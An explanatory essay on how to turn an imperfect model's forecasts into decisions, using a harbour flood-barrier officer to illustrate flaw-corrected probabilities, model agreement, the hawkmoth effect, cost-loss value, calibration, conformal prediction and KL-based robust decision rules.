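Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a rule for acting on a model's scores should also reflect the value of the results, be fair to different groups and have no harmful effects on the wider system. An average error counts a forecast 10 centimetres too high the same as one 10 centimetres too low, but in this city a flood costs twenty times as much as a needless closure. The program may also be much less accurate at the end of a narrow canal, where the poorest residents live, than at the harbour mouth. And if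 every port on the coast adopted the same program, they could all wrongly leave their gates open on the same night.

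## From the model's probability to one's own

The surge program gives a probability of 0.10 that the water will pass 110 centimetres tonight. This probability is model-conditional because the program calculates it from its own equations, which represent the sea floor as smooth, and doesn't account for the chance that those equations are misleading. The officer should close the barrier if her own credence is above 0.05. She would close it if she could simply adopt the program's 0.10, but she needs a way to get from that probability to her own.

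### Allowing for a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a rule for disasters that have never happened, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. When an expert calculates the probability of such a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

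The rule follows from the axioms of probability, so people can disagree only about the numbers to put into it. Suppose a report gives the disaster a probability of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Her credence should be

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of this comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a flaw in the report.

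The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal that found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results. But most were slips in rounding or copying, and few such slips would change whether an experiment is judged safe.

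According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Someone who puts the chance of a flaw in the argument behind that figure at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a billion, should have a credence in disaster of about 10⁻¹². That credence would be the same if Mangano had said 10⁻²⁰.

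The correction matters less for moderate probabilities if a flaw is unlikely. Ord and colleagues mention a rise from 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. The officer has more doubt about her program than this example assumes. If the program is unsound, she can fall back on the harbour's record, in which one storm in 40 caused a flood, a rate of 0.025. With P(A) = 0.5, her credence is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and she closes the barrier. With P(A) = 0.3, her credence is 0.0475, and she leaves the barrier open. Her decision changes when P(A) passes one third. Doubt about the program lowers her credence, whereas doubt about the collider report raised the reader's, because a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall.

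### When the assumptions are false

The officer still has to say what A means. If it means that all the program's assumptions are true, then P(A) = 0, because she knows that the sea floor is rough. The first term disappears and her credence is P(X given not A), or 0.025. It would be 0.025 whether the program gave a probability of 0.10 or 0.90, so the program would be no use to her. P(X given A) is also undefined on the usual definition, which divides by P(A). The collider report would have the same problem if its physicists had used even one idealization.

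Ord and colleagues avoid this by asking whether theories and models are adequate rather than correct. They call a representation adequate if it can predict the relevant features of a system with the required precision. They then divide A into three parts: the theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). If mistakes in calculation do not depend on the other two,

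P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C).

The officer might be 0.99 sure of the theory of how water moves, 0.5 sure that this program applies it well enough, and 0.98 sure that the code has no serious mistake. P(A) is then their product, about 0.49. The chance of a coding mistake is easy to forget, but NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program supplied figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

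This repair gives A a positive probability, but P(X given A) may no longer be 0.10. Suppose "adequate" means that an officer who relies on the forecast peak will be right about whether the streets will flood in 97 per cent of storms like tonight's. The program forecasts 100 centimetres, so she concludes that the streets will stay dry. If the program is adequate, the probability of a flood is 0.03 rather than 0.10. A program can be good enough at predicting floods even if its stated probabilities are badly wrong.

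P(X given A) equals the program's figure only if A also includes the claim that the program is calibrated, meaning that floods follow about one in ten of its 0.10 forecasts in storms of this kind. The officer must also have no relevant evidence that the program did not use. If a pilot radios that the gusts outside the harbour are already stronger than forecast, her credence should rise above 0.10 even if the program is perfectly calibrated. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* identifies a similar gap in statistics. The claim that a hypothesis is the best one does not imply any probabilities for the data, although the hypothesis itself does. Bayes' rule therefore cannot be applied if, as some people suggest, we assign a probability to that claim instead of to a hypothesis we know is false.

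Calibration is also hard to establish. Suppose the program gave a probability of 0.10 on 40 occasions and a flood followed 4 times. The observed rate matches the forecast, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 24 per cent, so the true rate could be on either side of the officer's threshold of 0.05. No record could be long enough to check a probability of one in a billion, so anyone who adopts such a figure has to rely on the theory behind it.

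The officer could also treat the output as she would a barometer reading. She doesn't ask whether a barometer is true, only how often a given reading comes before a storm. Suppose that the program gave figures near 0.10 before 30 per cent of floods and before 5 per cent of other storms. Starting from a credence of 0.025, Bayes' rule gives

(0.30 × 0.025) / (0.30 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975) ≈ 0.13.

She is certain that the program printed 0.10, so she avoids the problem of conditioning on a falsehood. But this method requires her to know what the program printed before many floods, and this city has had only one flood in 40 storms. She would have to borrow records from similar harbours or run the program on storms that predate it.

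### Supposing that a model is true

None of this explains what the program's 0.10 means before anyone has judged the program. Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, addresses this question for statistical models in general. If a die is fair, the probability of two sixes in two throws is 1/36, and everyone's credence conditional on the die being fair should match. But that probability statement would be true even if every real die were slightly biased, so it doesn't describe a real chance. This rules out an obvious justification for the match, the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which people should match their credences to the chances they know of, because nobody knows of a real chance of 1/36 here.

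Sprenger's answer comes from Frank Ramsey, who thought that people settle how strongly to believe E given H by supposing H and then arguing about E. Someone who supposes that a die is fair considers only possible worlds in which it is. In those worlds the chance of two sixes is 1/36, so Lewis's principle applies and gives a credence of 1/36. Sprenger allows the supposition to overrule what a person knows, so someone who knows that a die is loaded can still suppose that it is fair. On this reading, the program's 0.10 is the credence the officer would have in a flood, supposing that the wind and sea behave exactly as the program describes.

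Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, objects that there are two ways to suppose something. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, because we know Kennedy was shot. But it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't killed him, someone else would have. The first sentence uses what Dethier calls hypothetical supposition, in which we add a supposition to what we know. The second uses subjunctive supposition, in which we imagine a world where things went differently and drop whatever conflicts with it.

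The two can give very different probabilities. Dethier's climate example concerns the claim that humans are not responsible for recent warming. If we add this claim to what we know, including that the Earth has warmed, we should expect to find signs of another cause, such as a much brighter Sun. If we instead imagine a world in which humans had not warmed the climate, we should expect no warming and no such signs. Similarly, if the officer supposes that the sea floor is in fact smooth, she should conclude that the survey boats have been producing bad data for years, and she should wonder about the tide gauges too. If she instead imagines a world in which the floor were smooth, the surveys would have shown this and the water would run in more easily. The program calculates what would happen in this imagined case.

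Bayes' rule, as normally understood, uses hypothetical supposition, while Sprenger's argument needs subjunctive supposition whenever a model conflicts with known facts. Dethier considers two ways to resolve this mismatch. Sprenger could allow only hypothetical supposition, but if people already know that an assumption is false, adding it to what they know produces a contradiction. Or he could use subjunctive supposition throughout. His argument would then establish which beliefs to hold in worlds that do not exist, and Dethier sees no clear reason why that should matter for hypotheses about the actual world.

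The second way out seems better for the officer, but it is limited because the 0.10 describes an imaginary harbour. She still needs separate evidence that the real one behaves similarly enough. Sprenger largely agrees. He compares a statistical model to a simple calculation of a cannonball's path, which an engineer corrects for air resistance and checks against her experience. He says that how far people should adjust their beliefs to a model's figures depends on the model's adequacy. Dethier replies that if facts about a particular model and its target are what justify the adjustment, it is unclear why Sprenger needs the argument from supposition at all.

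### Weights on false models

Forecasters often run several models and average the results. Suppose three surge programs give flood probabilities of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.20, and the forecasters give them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.07 + 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.098. This would be a sensible credence if the weights were the probabilities that each program is true, but all three are false because they treat the sea floor as smooth. Adding a fourth hypothesis, "none of these", doesn't help because, as Sprenger points out, it would get all the weight, leaving no way to distinguish between the others.

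*New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* offers two readings of such weights, closeness to the truth and truth on a false supposition, and on both the weights depend on what people want to do. In one of its examples, scientists use a straight line to relate a storm's air pressure to its wind speed, although they know the real relationship is curved. An engineer designing a building to withstand strong winds might count a line as close to the truth if its largest error is small. Given modest background knowledge, certain steep lines cannot be the closest by this measure, so they get a weight of zero. If closeness instead meant having the smallest possible error at some point, steep lines would get more weight, because they are more likely to cross the true curve somewhere.

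Surge programs raise the same question. One program might always be off by 8 centimetres, while another is usually off by 2 but is off by 40 in fast-moving storms. Someone who wants the smallest typical error would give the second more weight, and someone who fears floods would probably prefer the first. Once they agree on a measure, they still can't take the weighted average as their credence, because even the closest of the three programs may not be close to the truth.

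### When models agree

If all three programs forecast a flood, the officer will be more worried than if only one does. The ecologist Richard Levins defended this reasoning in 1966 with the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that if several models of a population make different simplifications and still give the same result, the result probably depends on what they have in common and not on any one simplification. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if all the models are false, it is unclear why a result they share should be true.

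Even so, agreement can be evidence if the models would be less likely to agree when the result is false. Suppose each program forecasts a flood before 80 per cent of floods and before 10 per cent of storms that cause no flood. One such forecast raises the officer's credence from 0.025 to about 0.17. If a second program's mistakes are independent of the first's, its agreement raises her credence to about 0.62. But suppose both programs use the same wind forecast, so the second repeats half of the first's false alarms. If it also repeats 90 per cent of the first's correct alarms, its agreement raises her credence only to about 0.27. If the second program is a copy of the first, her credence stays at about 0.17.

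Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second argument that a disaster is unlikely, because two independent arguments are less likely to both be flawed than a single argument is to be flawed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if half of the risk in each comes from a theory that both use, the chance that every argument is flawed is at least 1 in 2,000, however many arguments rely on that theory.

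In her 2011 paper *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker found that none of the arguments she considered allowed scientists to infer, just from the agreement of today's models, that a hypothesis about the future climate was likely to be true. She called her findings disappointing. Today's models are simply those that research groups happened to build, and the groups borrow code and approximations from each other. They also face the same limits on computing power, so they all have to simplify clouds.

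Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic. The models that reproduce recent warming differ in many ways, but they all include the effect of greenhouse gases, for which scientists have independent evidence from physics and observations. She thinks that this evidence, together with the agreement across varied models, helps confirm that greenhouse gases cause the warming. Dethier argued in a separate paper that agreement between models supports a hypothesis under the same conditions as agreement between experiments. This seems right, since two thermometers from the same faulty batch can also agree on the wrong temperature. It also narrows the disagreement between Parker and Lloyd, because Parker asks what agreement adds by itself, while Lloyd's case depends heavily on evidence for what the models share. That evidence gives much stronger support to the claim that greenhouse gases warm the Earth than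 to a detailed forecast of rainfall in one valley.

### Betting on a nearly perfect model

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that a program with small errors may still give probabilities with large errors. They imagine a demon who can calculate anything and knows exactly how many fish are in a pond and how their number changes. He has two apprentices who can calculate just as well but can only measure the number of fish approximately. The senior apprentice knows the true law for how the number changes, while the junior one has a slightly wrong law.

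Let *r* be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and *r*′ the same fraction a week later. The junior apprentice uses

*r*′ = 4*r*(1 − *r*).

The true law is

*r*′ = 0.9 × 4*r*(1 − *r*) + 0.1 × (16/5)(*r* − 2*r*³ + *r*⁴).

The two curves look almost identical on a graph. They differ most when *r* is about 0.853, where the apprentice predicts 0.500 for the next week and the true value is 0.495.

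Because the apprentices' measurements are imprecise, they start with 1,024 possible values of *r* close to the true one. They apply their laws to each value and get their probabilities by counting how many end up in each of 32 equal ranges between 0 and 1. The apprentices' probabilities are fairly similar after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the junior apprentice considers what actually happens very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 starting points, and after eight weeks the junior apprentice's probabilities were similar to the senior's in only about a quarter of cases.

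This failure happens quickly because the pond is chaotic. Under the junior apprentice's law, small differences double every week on average. A difference of 0.005 after the first week grows to about 0.04 after the fourth, slightly more than the width of one range. By the eighth week it would be about 0.64, most of the way across the scale.

The junior apprentice then opens a casino that takes bets on where *r* will be in four weeks, when his probabilities still look good. He pays out one divided by his probability, so a £1 bet on a range with a probability of 0.02 pays £50 if it wins. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each. Each bets a tenth of his money every round, one on ranges to which the apprentice gives a probability above 1/2, another on those with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the least likely ranges. After 2,500 rounds, seven of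 the nine had at least ten times as much money as they started with, and the other two were broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and ran the game from 2,048 starting points, most casinos failed within a few rounds and the last failed after 40.

Gamblers can win without knowing more than the casino because the casino pays out so much on events it underrates. If the fish enter the range that the casino gives a probability of 0.02 one time in ten, a gambler who keeps betting on it gets back £5 on average for every £1. The casino makes money on the ranges it overrates, but it can win no more than the stakes on them, while it can lose many times the stakes on the ranges it underrates.

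Frigg and colleagues argue against having the apprentice spread his credence over all possible models instead of relying on one. They say that nobody has defined the set of all possible models, and that there is no obvious way to assign probabilities over it. The models people can build may also not include the true one. They suggest shortening the odds instead. In one version, the casino treats every event as having at least a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.05, only two of the seven winning gamblers still made money; with 0.1 only one did, and with 0.2 none did.

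The resulting numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities. With a minimum of 0.2, the casino might use 0.95 for an event and 0.2 for its not happening, a total of 1.15. Frigg and colleagues think that people with imperfect models are entitled only to degrees of belief like these, but they leave open how to make decisions with them. If the officer used them as credences with a minimum of 0.1, she would close the barrier for every storm.

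### How common the problem is

Erica Thompson named this sensitivity to a model's structure the hawkmoth effect, after the better-known butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in the starting conditions grows into a large one. According to *Climate modelling and structural stability*, people use the term "a bit loosely". Frigg and colleagues support their general claim with mathematical work on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations change its behaviour only slightly. Systems of more than two dimensions have no general guarantee of this stability. Frigg and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model to show that it is stable, and they single out a British project that gave probabilities for local weather as far ahead as the 2090s. They do not doubt that humans are warming the climate. They admit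 that they have no rigorous proof that probabilities will diverge in general, only plausible arguments.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, read this as an argument by analogy from the pond to climate models. They distinguish a narrow reading, which would affect only some climate projections, from a very broad one, and argue that many climate projections differ from the pond in ways that weaken the analogy. Frigg and colleagues also say that precise forecasts are more at risk than general ones. The apprentice cannot say which of the 32 ranges the fish will be in after eight weeks, but naming one range is a much more precise forecast than saying that the planet will be warmer in 2100 if people burn more coal.

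Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg ask in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) whether errors in a model's structure ruin a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does. They accept that this seems to happen in some cases, but question how common it is. The definition of stability gives this doubt some support. A system can count as unstable because of one kind of small change, even if most small changes do little, and the definition doesn't specify how quickly the behaviour must change. But a forecaster wants to know what her own model's errors will do in the next few days. Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that the 2017 paper's criticisms fail.

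The result in the pond example also depends on how precisely the apprentices measure the fish. They start with such a narrow spread of values that an error of 0.005 soon puts the junior apprentice's whole forecast in the wrong place. If they had known *r* only to within 0.05, that uncertainty would have kept doubling, and both forecasts would have covered most of the scale within about four weeks. The junior apprentice's forecast would have been vague, but it would seldom have given the true outcome almost no probability. Model error is therefore most dangerous when it is large compared with the uncertainty a forecast already includes.

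The officer is better placed than the apprentice in this respect. Friction damps the movement of water in a harbour, so a small error in a surge program usually stays small instead of doubling. But the weather is chaotic, so she should worry more about a wind forecast made a week ahead than about one for tonight. In either case, she can ask whether the forecast's spread allows for errors in the equations or only for errors in the starting measurements.

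### Leaving "model-land"

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) say that people are in "model-land" when they treat a model's quantities as real. An engineer in model-land might compare a hundred barrier designs in the surge program and choose the one with the lowest simulated flood damage. But the program assumes a smooth sea floor, so the best design in the simulation may not be the best for the real city. Thompson and Smith think that decisions are more robust when they are based on estimates of real quantities with clearly stated uncertainty, even if nobody can say which option is best.

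Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get from a model's probability to one's own. If a model makes many forecasts that can soon be checked, as in weather forecasting, its users can compare them with what happened and correct the probabilities. If the outcome is decades away or the conditions are new, they need expert judgement. Experts can consider what the model leaves out and estimate how likely it is to be badly wrong. Their estimates may be poor, particularly if they have spent their careers on the same model, but an expert who says nothing about this risk leaves users to assume that it is zero. Thompson and Smith add that modellers should sometimes explain why today's models are inadequate for a task instead of giving a number.

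The IPCC took the second way in its Fifth Assessment Report in 2013. For the scenario with the highest emissions, the middle 90 per cent of the models' results put the world 2.6 to 4.8 °C warmer at the end of this century than in 1986–2005. Someone who took the spread of the models as a probability would give this range a 90 per cent chance. The IPCC called it only "likely", a term it uses for a probability of at least 66 per cent, because the models might share errors or leave something out.

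The total-probability rule can illustrate how much doubt this could involve. If the range has a probability of 0.9 when the models are adequate and 0.5 when they are not, and the probability that they are adequate is 0.4, then the range has an overall probability of 0.66. The IPCC did not publish such a calculation. As Sprenger notes, its probabilities are the experts' own degrees of belief. After the downgrade, up to 34 per cent of the probability could lie outside the range, but anyone planning sea defences cannot tell from the word "likely" how much of it lies above 4.8 °C, where the damage would be greatest.

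The Sixth Assessment Report, whose volume on physical science appeared in 2021, combined the models' projections with observations of past warming and a separate estimate of climate sensitivity, which drew on several kinds of evidence. The IPCC did this, rather than start from the models' spread and lower the confidence, because many of the newest models projected too much warming. For the highest scenario, the result was a best estimate of 4.4 °C above the 1850–1900 average and a range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C, which the IPCC called "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90 per cent. The two reports' ranges are not directly comparable, because the baseline and the scenarios had changed. But a planner who trusts the experts' judgement of how independent their lines of evidence are can now assign roughly 5 per cent to warming above 5.7 °C in that scenario and include it in her costs.

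## Decision rules that do not require a true model

So far the officer has tried to turn the program's output into a credence of her own. She could instead ask how people fare, on average, if they simply act on a forecast. Meteorologists assess forecasts this way with the cost-loss problem, in which someone can pay a fixed cost to avoid a larger loss.

### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a fishing village and a container port each have a flood barrier. In both places, one storm in ten floods the streets if the barrier is open, and a flood costs €1 million. Closing the barrier costs €200,000 in the village and €600,000 in the port, where large ships have to wait. Both places receive the same forecast, which is either "flood" or "no flood". It gives warning of 70 per cent of floods and a false alarm before 10 per cent of other storms.

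In 100 storms the village would get 7 correct warnings and 9 false alarms, so it would close its barrier 16 times and pay 320. Another 3 floods would arrive without warning and cost 300. The total is 620, or 6.2 per storm. Without a forecast, the village's cheapest policy would be never to close, which costs 10 per storm. With perfect foresight it would close for the ten floods only and pay 2 per storm. The forecast therefore saves 3.8 out of a possible 8. This fraction is its relative value, for which *predictability and economic value* gives the formula

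*V* = (cost without forecast − cost with forecast) / (cost without forecast − cost with perfect foresight).

For the village, *V* is 0.475, so the forecast helps. For the port, the three costs are 10 without the forecast, 12.6 with it and 6 with perfect foresight, so *V* is −0.65 and the same forecast, with the same errors, does harm.

A flood follows only 7 of the 16 warnings, or 44 per cent, so obeying a warning is worthwhile only if closing costs less than 44. In the port it costs 60. A flood also follows 3 of the 84 all-clears, or 3.6 per cent, so anyone who could close for less than 3.6 should do so in every storm. The forecast is useful only to people whose costs lie between these two figures. According to ECMWF's *decisions decisions*, a user for whom the value is negative should ignore the forecast and go by how often the event happens. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and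 climate research, points out that the value is highest for a user whose ratio of cost to loss equals that frequency. Here that would be someone who pays 10 to close, for whom *V* is 0.6. Without a forecast, always closing and never closing would cost this person the same, so they have the most to gain from one.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to usefulness. CAWCR's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of little use to almost anyone despite being nearly always right. It may also be worth forecasting fog at an airport too often, because a missed fog does much more harm than a false alarm. The forecasters could serve both the village and the port by publishing a probability and letting each place apply its own threshold. The port would then close on the rare nights when the probability was above 0.6.

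This calculation depends on someone having measured the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and on both staying the same, but not on how the forecast works. If the 70 per cent hit rate came from 7 hits in 10 floods, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. At 35 per cent, the village would pay 9 per storm, and the forecast would hardly be worth having.

### Calibration and what it omits

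Calibration offers a similar guarantee for forecasts that give probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard result that, if a forecast is calibrated, no rule that uses only the forecast gives a lower average loss than acting as if its probabilities were true. If floods follow one in ten of the surge program's 0.10 forecasts, the officer should therefore close the barrier whenever the program gives 0.10, however wrong it is about the sea floor.

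But a calibrated forecast can be useless. *Safe Probability* (Grünwald, 2016) mentions a weather forecaster in the Netherlands who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. She is roughly calibrated, because it rains there on about half of all days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. In the officer's city, a program that gave 0.025 before every storm would be calibrated too, but its forecasts would never reach the officer's threshold of 0.05, so she would never close the barrier.

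Calibration can also hide differences between storms. Suppose half of the program's 0.10 forecasts are made when the wind is from the north and half when it is from the south-east, and floods follow 18 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. The program is calibrated at 0.10, but the guarantee covers only rules based solely on its forecast, so an officer who also checks the wind can do better by closing only when it is from the north.

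### Calibration for a decision

Full calibration becomes very hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a program uses a photograph of a skin lesion to give probabilities for seven diseases. Even rounded to the nearest tenth, those probabilities can form 8,008 combinations. Checking them all would require enough patients with each combination to see how often each disease occurred.

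Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, noticed that a doctor choosing between a few treatments doesn't need this much. An error in the probabilities matters to her only if it changes her choice or misleads her about the loss to expect from it, where loss measures how bad an outcome is. The paper calls a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of users if, for every loss function and decision rule in the set, the average loss calculated from the predictions equals the average loss actually incurred. A doctor in the set then knows her average loss in advance, and she could not lower it by adopting the rule of another user in the set.

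The surge program could have this property for one officer and lack it for another. Suppose it gives only the probabilities 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30, and floods follow these forecasts 1, 15 and 25 per cent of the time, so it is badly calibrated at 0.10 and 0.30. The officer closes the barrier at both, which is also the right decision at the true rates, and pays the 1 million she expected. At a harbour where closing costs 4 million, the threshold is 0.20, so the officer there leaves the barrier open at 0.10. She expects an average flood loss of 2 million on these nights, but the actual average is 3 million.

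Zhao and colleagues also showed how to adjust a finished predictor until it is decision-calibrated for everyone who chooses among a limited number of actions. The data required grows at a manageable rate, not exponentially, with the number of actions and outcomes. On photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, the method led to better decisions and better estimates of the resulting losses than existing corrections did. But it is less practical than these results suggest, because the calculation can be slow even with enough data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows, for the case of two actions, that decision calibration is computationally inefficient.

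The guarantee also holds only on average over everyone the predictor assesses, and Zhao and colleagues warn readers not to take it as a promise about individual decisions. A doctor may know that the average loss from her treatment choices over a year will match what she expects, and still have no assurance about the patient in front of her.

### Safe for some questions

A model can also be dependable for some questions and useless for others. Grünwald mentions a popular method for sorting documents by topic, which treats the words of a text as if they were drawn independently from a bag. It finds topics well, but nobody would use it to predict the next word of a sentence. Standard statistical methods don't rule out that use, and Grünwald wanted a way to mark the difference. Roughly, he calls a probability distribution safe for a prediction if the prediction will turn out as good as one would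 expect if the distribution were true.

His first example can be set at a harbour. Suppose a flood follows one storm in ten, and a ferry stays in port for half of all storms. The harbour officer suspects that floods are related to the ferry's movements, but doesn't know whether they are more common when it stays or when it leaves. Tonight it is in port. If she considers every relation she cannot exclude, the probability of a flood could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The range would be the same if the ferry had left. She knew the probability was 0.1 before she checked where the ferry was, and now she seems to know less, which would have happened whatever she saw. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

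She can avoid it by ignoring the ferry and using 0.1. This figure is probably false for tonight, but it is safe for her purpose. As long as a flood costs the city the same whether or not the ferry is in port, her average cost over many storms will be what she expects, however the ferry and floods are related. The figure is unsafe for the ferry company because its loss depends on whether the ferry is in port. Suppose the company loses 100 if there is a flood while the ferry is in port, and nothing otherwise. Using 0.1, it would expect to lose an average of 5 per storm. Its actual average loss would be 10 if every flood came while the ferry was in port, and 0 if none did.

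Grünwald also applies the idea to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers her the remaining one. Most solutions assume that when the host has two goats to choose from, he picks at random, which makes the probability of winning by switching 2/3. If he instead chooses the door he opened with probability *h* in such cases, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + *h*), which lies between 1/2 and 1. So even if the contestant is wrong about how the host chooses, and therefore about her chances, switching never makes her less likely to win.

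These guarantees depend on the true distribution being in the set that the decision-maker regards as possible. In the harbour example, the set contains every relation between floods and the ferry, but fixes the rate of floods at one in ten. If the sea has risen and the rate is now one in five, ignoring the ferry will not protect anyone. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to include a statement of which conclusions people can safely draw from it, but he admits that his own formulation is too complicated for this to become common practice.

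### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range that contains the true value a stated proportion of the time. The officer could apply it to the surge program using the errors of the last 40 forecasts. Before looking at them, she decides to use the 38th smallest. She then lists the errors in order of size, ignoring whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Suppose the 38th is 10 centimetres. Since the program forecasts a peak of 100 centimetres tonight, her range is 90 to 110 centimetres.

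Tonight's error will be the 41st. If the 41 storms are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to have come in any order, then tonight's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 38th smallest of the earlier errors is at least 38 in 41, or about 93 per cent. This argument requires no assumptions about the sea floor. A worse program would have larger errors and give a wider range, but the 93 per cent would still hold.

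The argument does need exchangeability. The officer cannot assume it if tonight's storm comes in a different season from the 40 past storms, if the weather service has changed its wind forecasts, or if the programmers tuned the program on those same storms. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to storms on average, so the ranges could miss the peak much more often in storms that peak near 110 centimetres.

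According to Kiyani and colleagues, a decision-maker should want a range rather than a probability if she cares less about her average result than about the result she can count on with, say, 95 per cent probability (in finance, the value at risk). They proved that such a person loses nothing by working from well-chosen ranges. If she knows only how often her ranges contain the truth, she should choose the action whose worst result within the range is best. They also give a procedure for building ranges from any predictive model to suit what a particular user stands to lose.

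No height between 90 and 110 centimetres floods the streets, so the officer leaves the barrier open, because doing so causes no loss even in the worst case within that range. If she wanted 95 per cent instead of 93, she would have to use the 39th smallest error. If that error were 17 centimetres, the range would be 83 to 117, which includes heights that flood the streets, and she would close the barrier. Her decision therefore depends on whether she chooses 93 or 95 per cent, and the theory does not determine that choice.

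The rule also doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes outside the range are. Up to 3 storms in 41 could fall outside the narrower range. If all of those were floods, leaving the barrier open would cost almost 1.5 million euros on average, against 1 million for closing it. Calibrated probabilities, if available, are better for someone who wants a low average cost. The 93 per cent applies to all storms together, but the officer mostly wants to be sure about the nights when she leaves the barrier open. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) discusses guarantees that hold for each action separately.

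### Allowing for nearby distributions

All of these methods rely on a record that resembles the future. Other rules assume that the model's probabilities are wrong and try to limit the damage. The oldest is the minimax rule, for which the statistician Abraham Wald provided axioms in 1950. Under this rule, people choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that this treats nature as an enemy who sees your choice and then does the most harm possible, regardless of the evidence. The officer, for example, would close the barrier even if the only sign of danger were a strong breeze.

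The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed something less extreme, partly by borrowing from engineers who design control systems. They consider the worst case only among probability distributions that are close to the model's. To measure closeness, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the model gives each outcome *x* a probability *p*(*x*), and another distribution gives it *q*(*x*), the divergence of *q* from *p* is

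*D* = Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)),

where Σ means adding up over all outcomes and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. If the model gives a flood a probability of 0.04, an alternative that gives it 0.10 has a divergence of about 0.034. An alternative that gives it 0.05 has a divergence of only 0.0012.

An officer who trusted the 0.04 would leave the barrier open. If she wanted protection against every distribution with a divergence of up to 0.0012, she would have to close it, because one of them reaches her threshold. Watson and Holmes recommend this kind of calculation to check how fragile a decision is. They take "wrong" in Box's saying to mean misspecified and "useful" to mean helpful for making decisions, so whether an error matters depends on the decision. For example, suppose the time between two storms follows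 an exponential distribution with an average of one week, and a statistician wrongly uses a normal distribution with the same average and spread. Her model gives the right average, but it also gives a 16 per cent probability that the time between storms is negative, which is impossible.

In another version of the idea, the alternative distribution can be any distance from the model's, but distance counts against it. A decision-maker values an action at the lowest figure that any distribution *q* gives for

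(average utility under *q*) + *k* × *D*,

where *k* is a positive number. When *k* is large, distant distributions hardly matter to her, so she more or less trusts the model. When *k* is small, she worries about distributions that are far away. The lowest figure works out as

−*k* log E[exp(−*u*/*k*)],

where *u* is utility and E is the average under the original model.

Suppose a model gives a shopkeeper a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. His expected loss is 1. With *k* = 20, the average in the formula is 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(5), or about 2.47. The value of his position is −20 × log 2.47, or about −18, so he would pay up to about 18 to remove the risk. With *k* = 50, the average is about 1.064, and he would pay only about 3. If an insurer offers to cover the loss for 5, he buys the cover only if *k* is below about 36.

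### Who sets *k*

The formula does not determine which *k* is reasonable, but it may help to look at the worst case the shopkeeper is protecting himself against. The worst-case probability of a loss is 60 per cent at *k* = 20 and 7 per cent at *k* = 50. Hansen and Sargent have suggested choosing *k* so that the worst case would be hard to distinguish from the model with the available data. By this test, *k* = 20 is far too cautious if the shopkeeper has had ten years without a loss, because a 60 per cent chance of loss each year would give such a run a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Choosing *k* = 50 is defensible, because a 7 per cent chance would be just about believable even after forty years without a loss, a run that would then have a probability of about 6 per cent.

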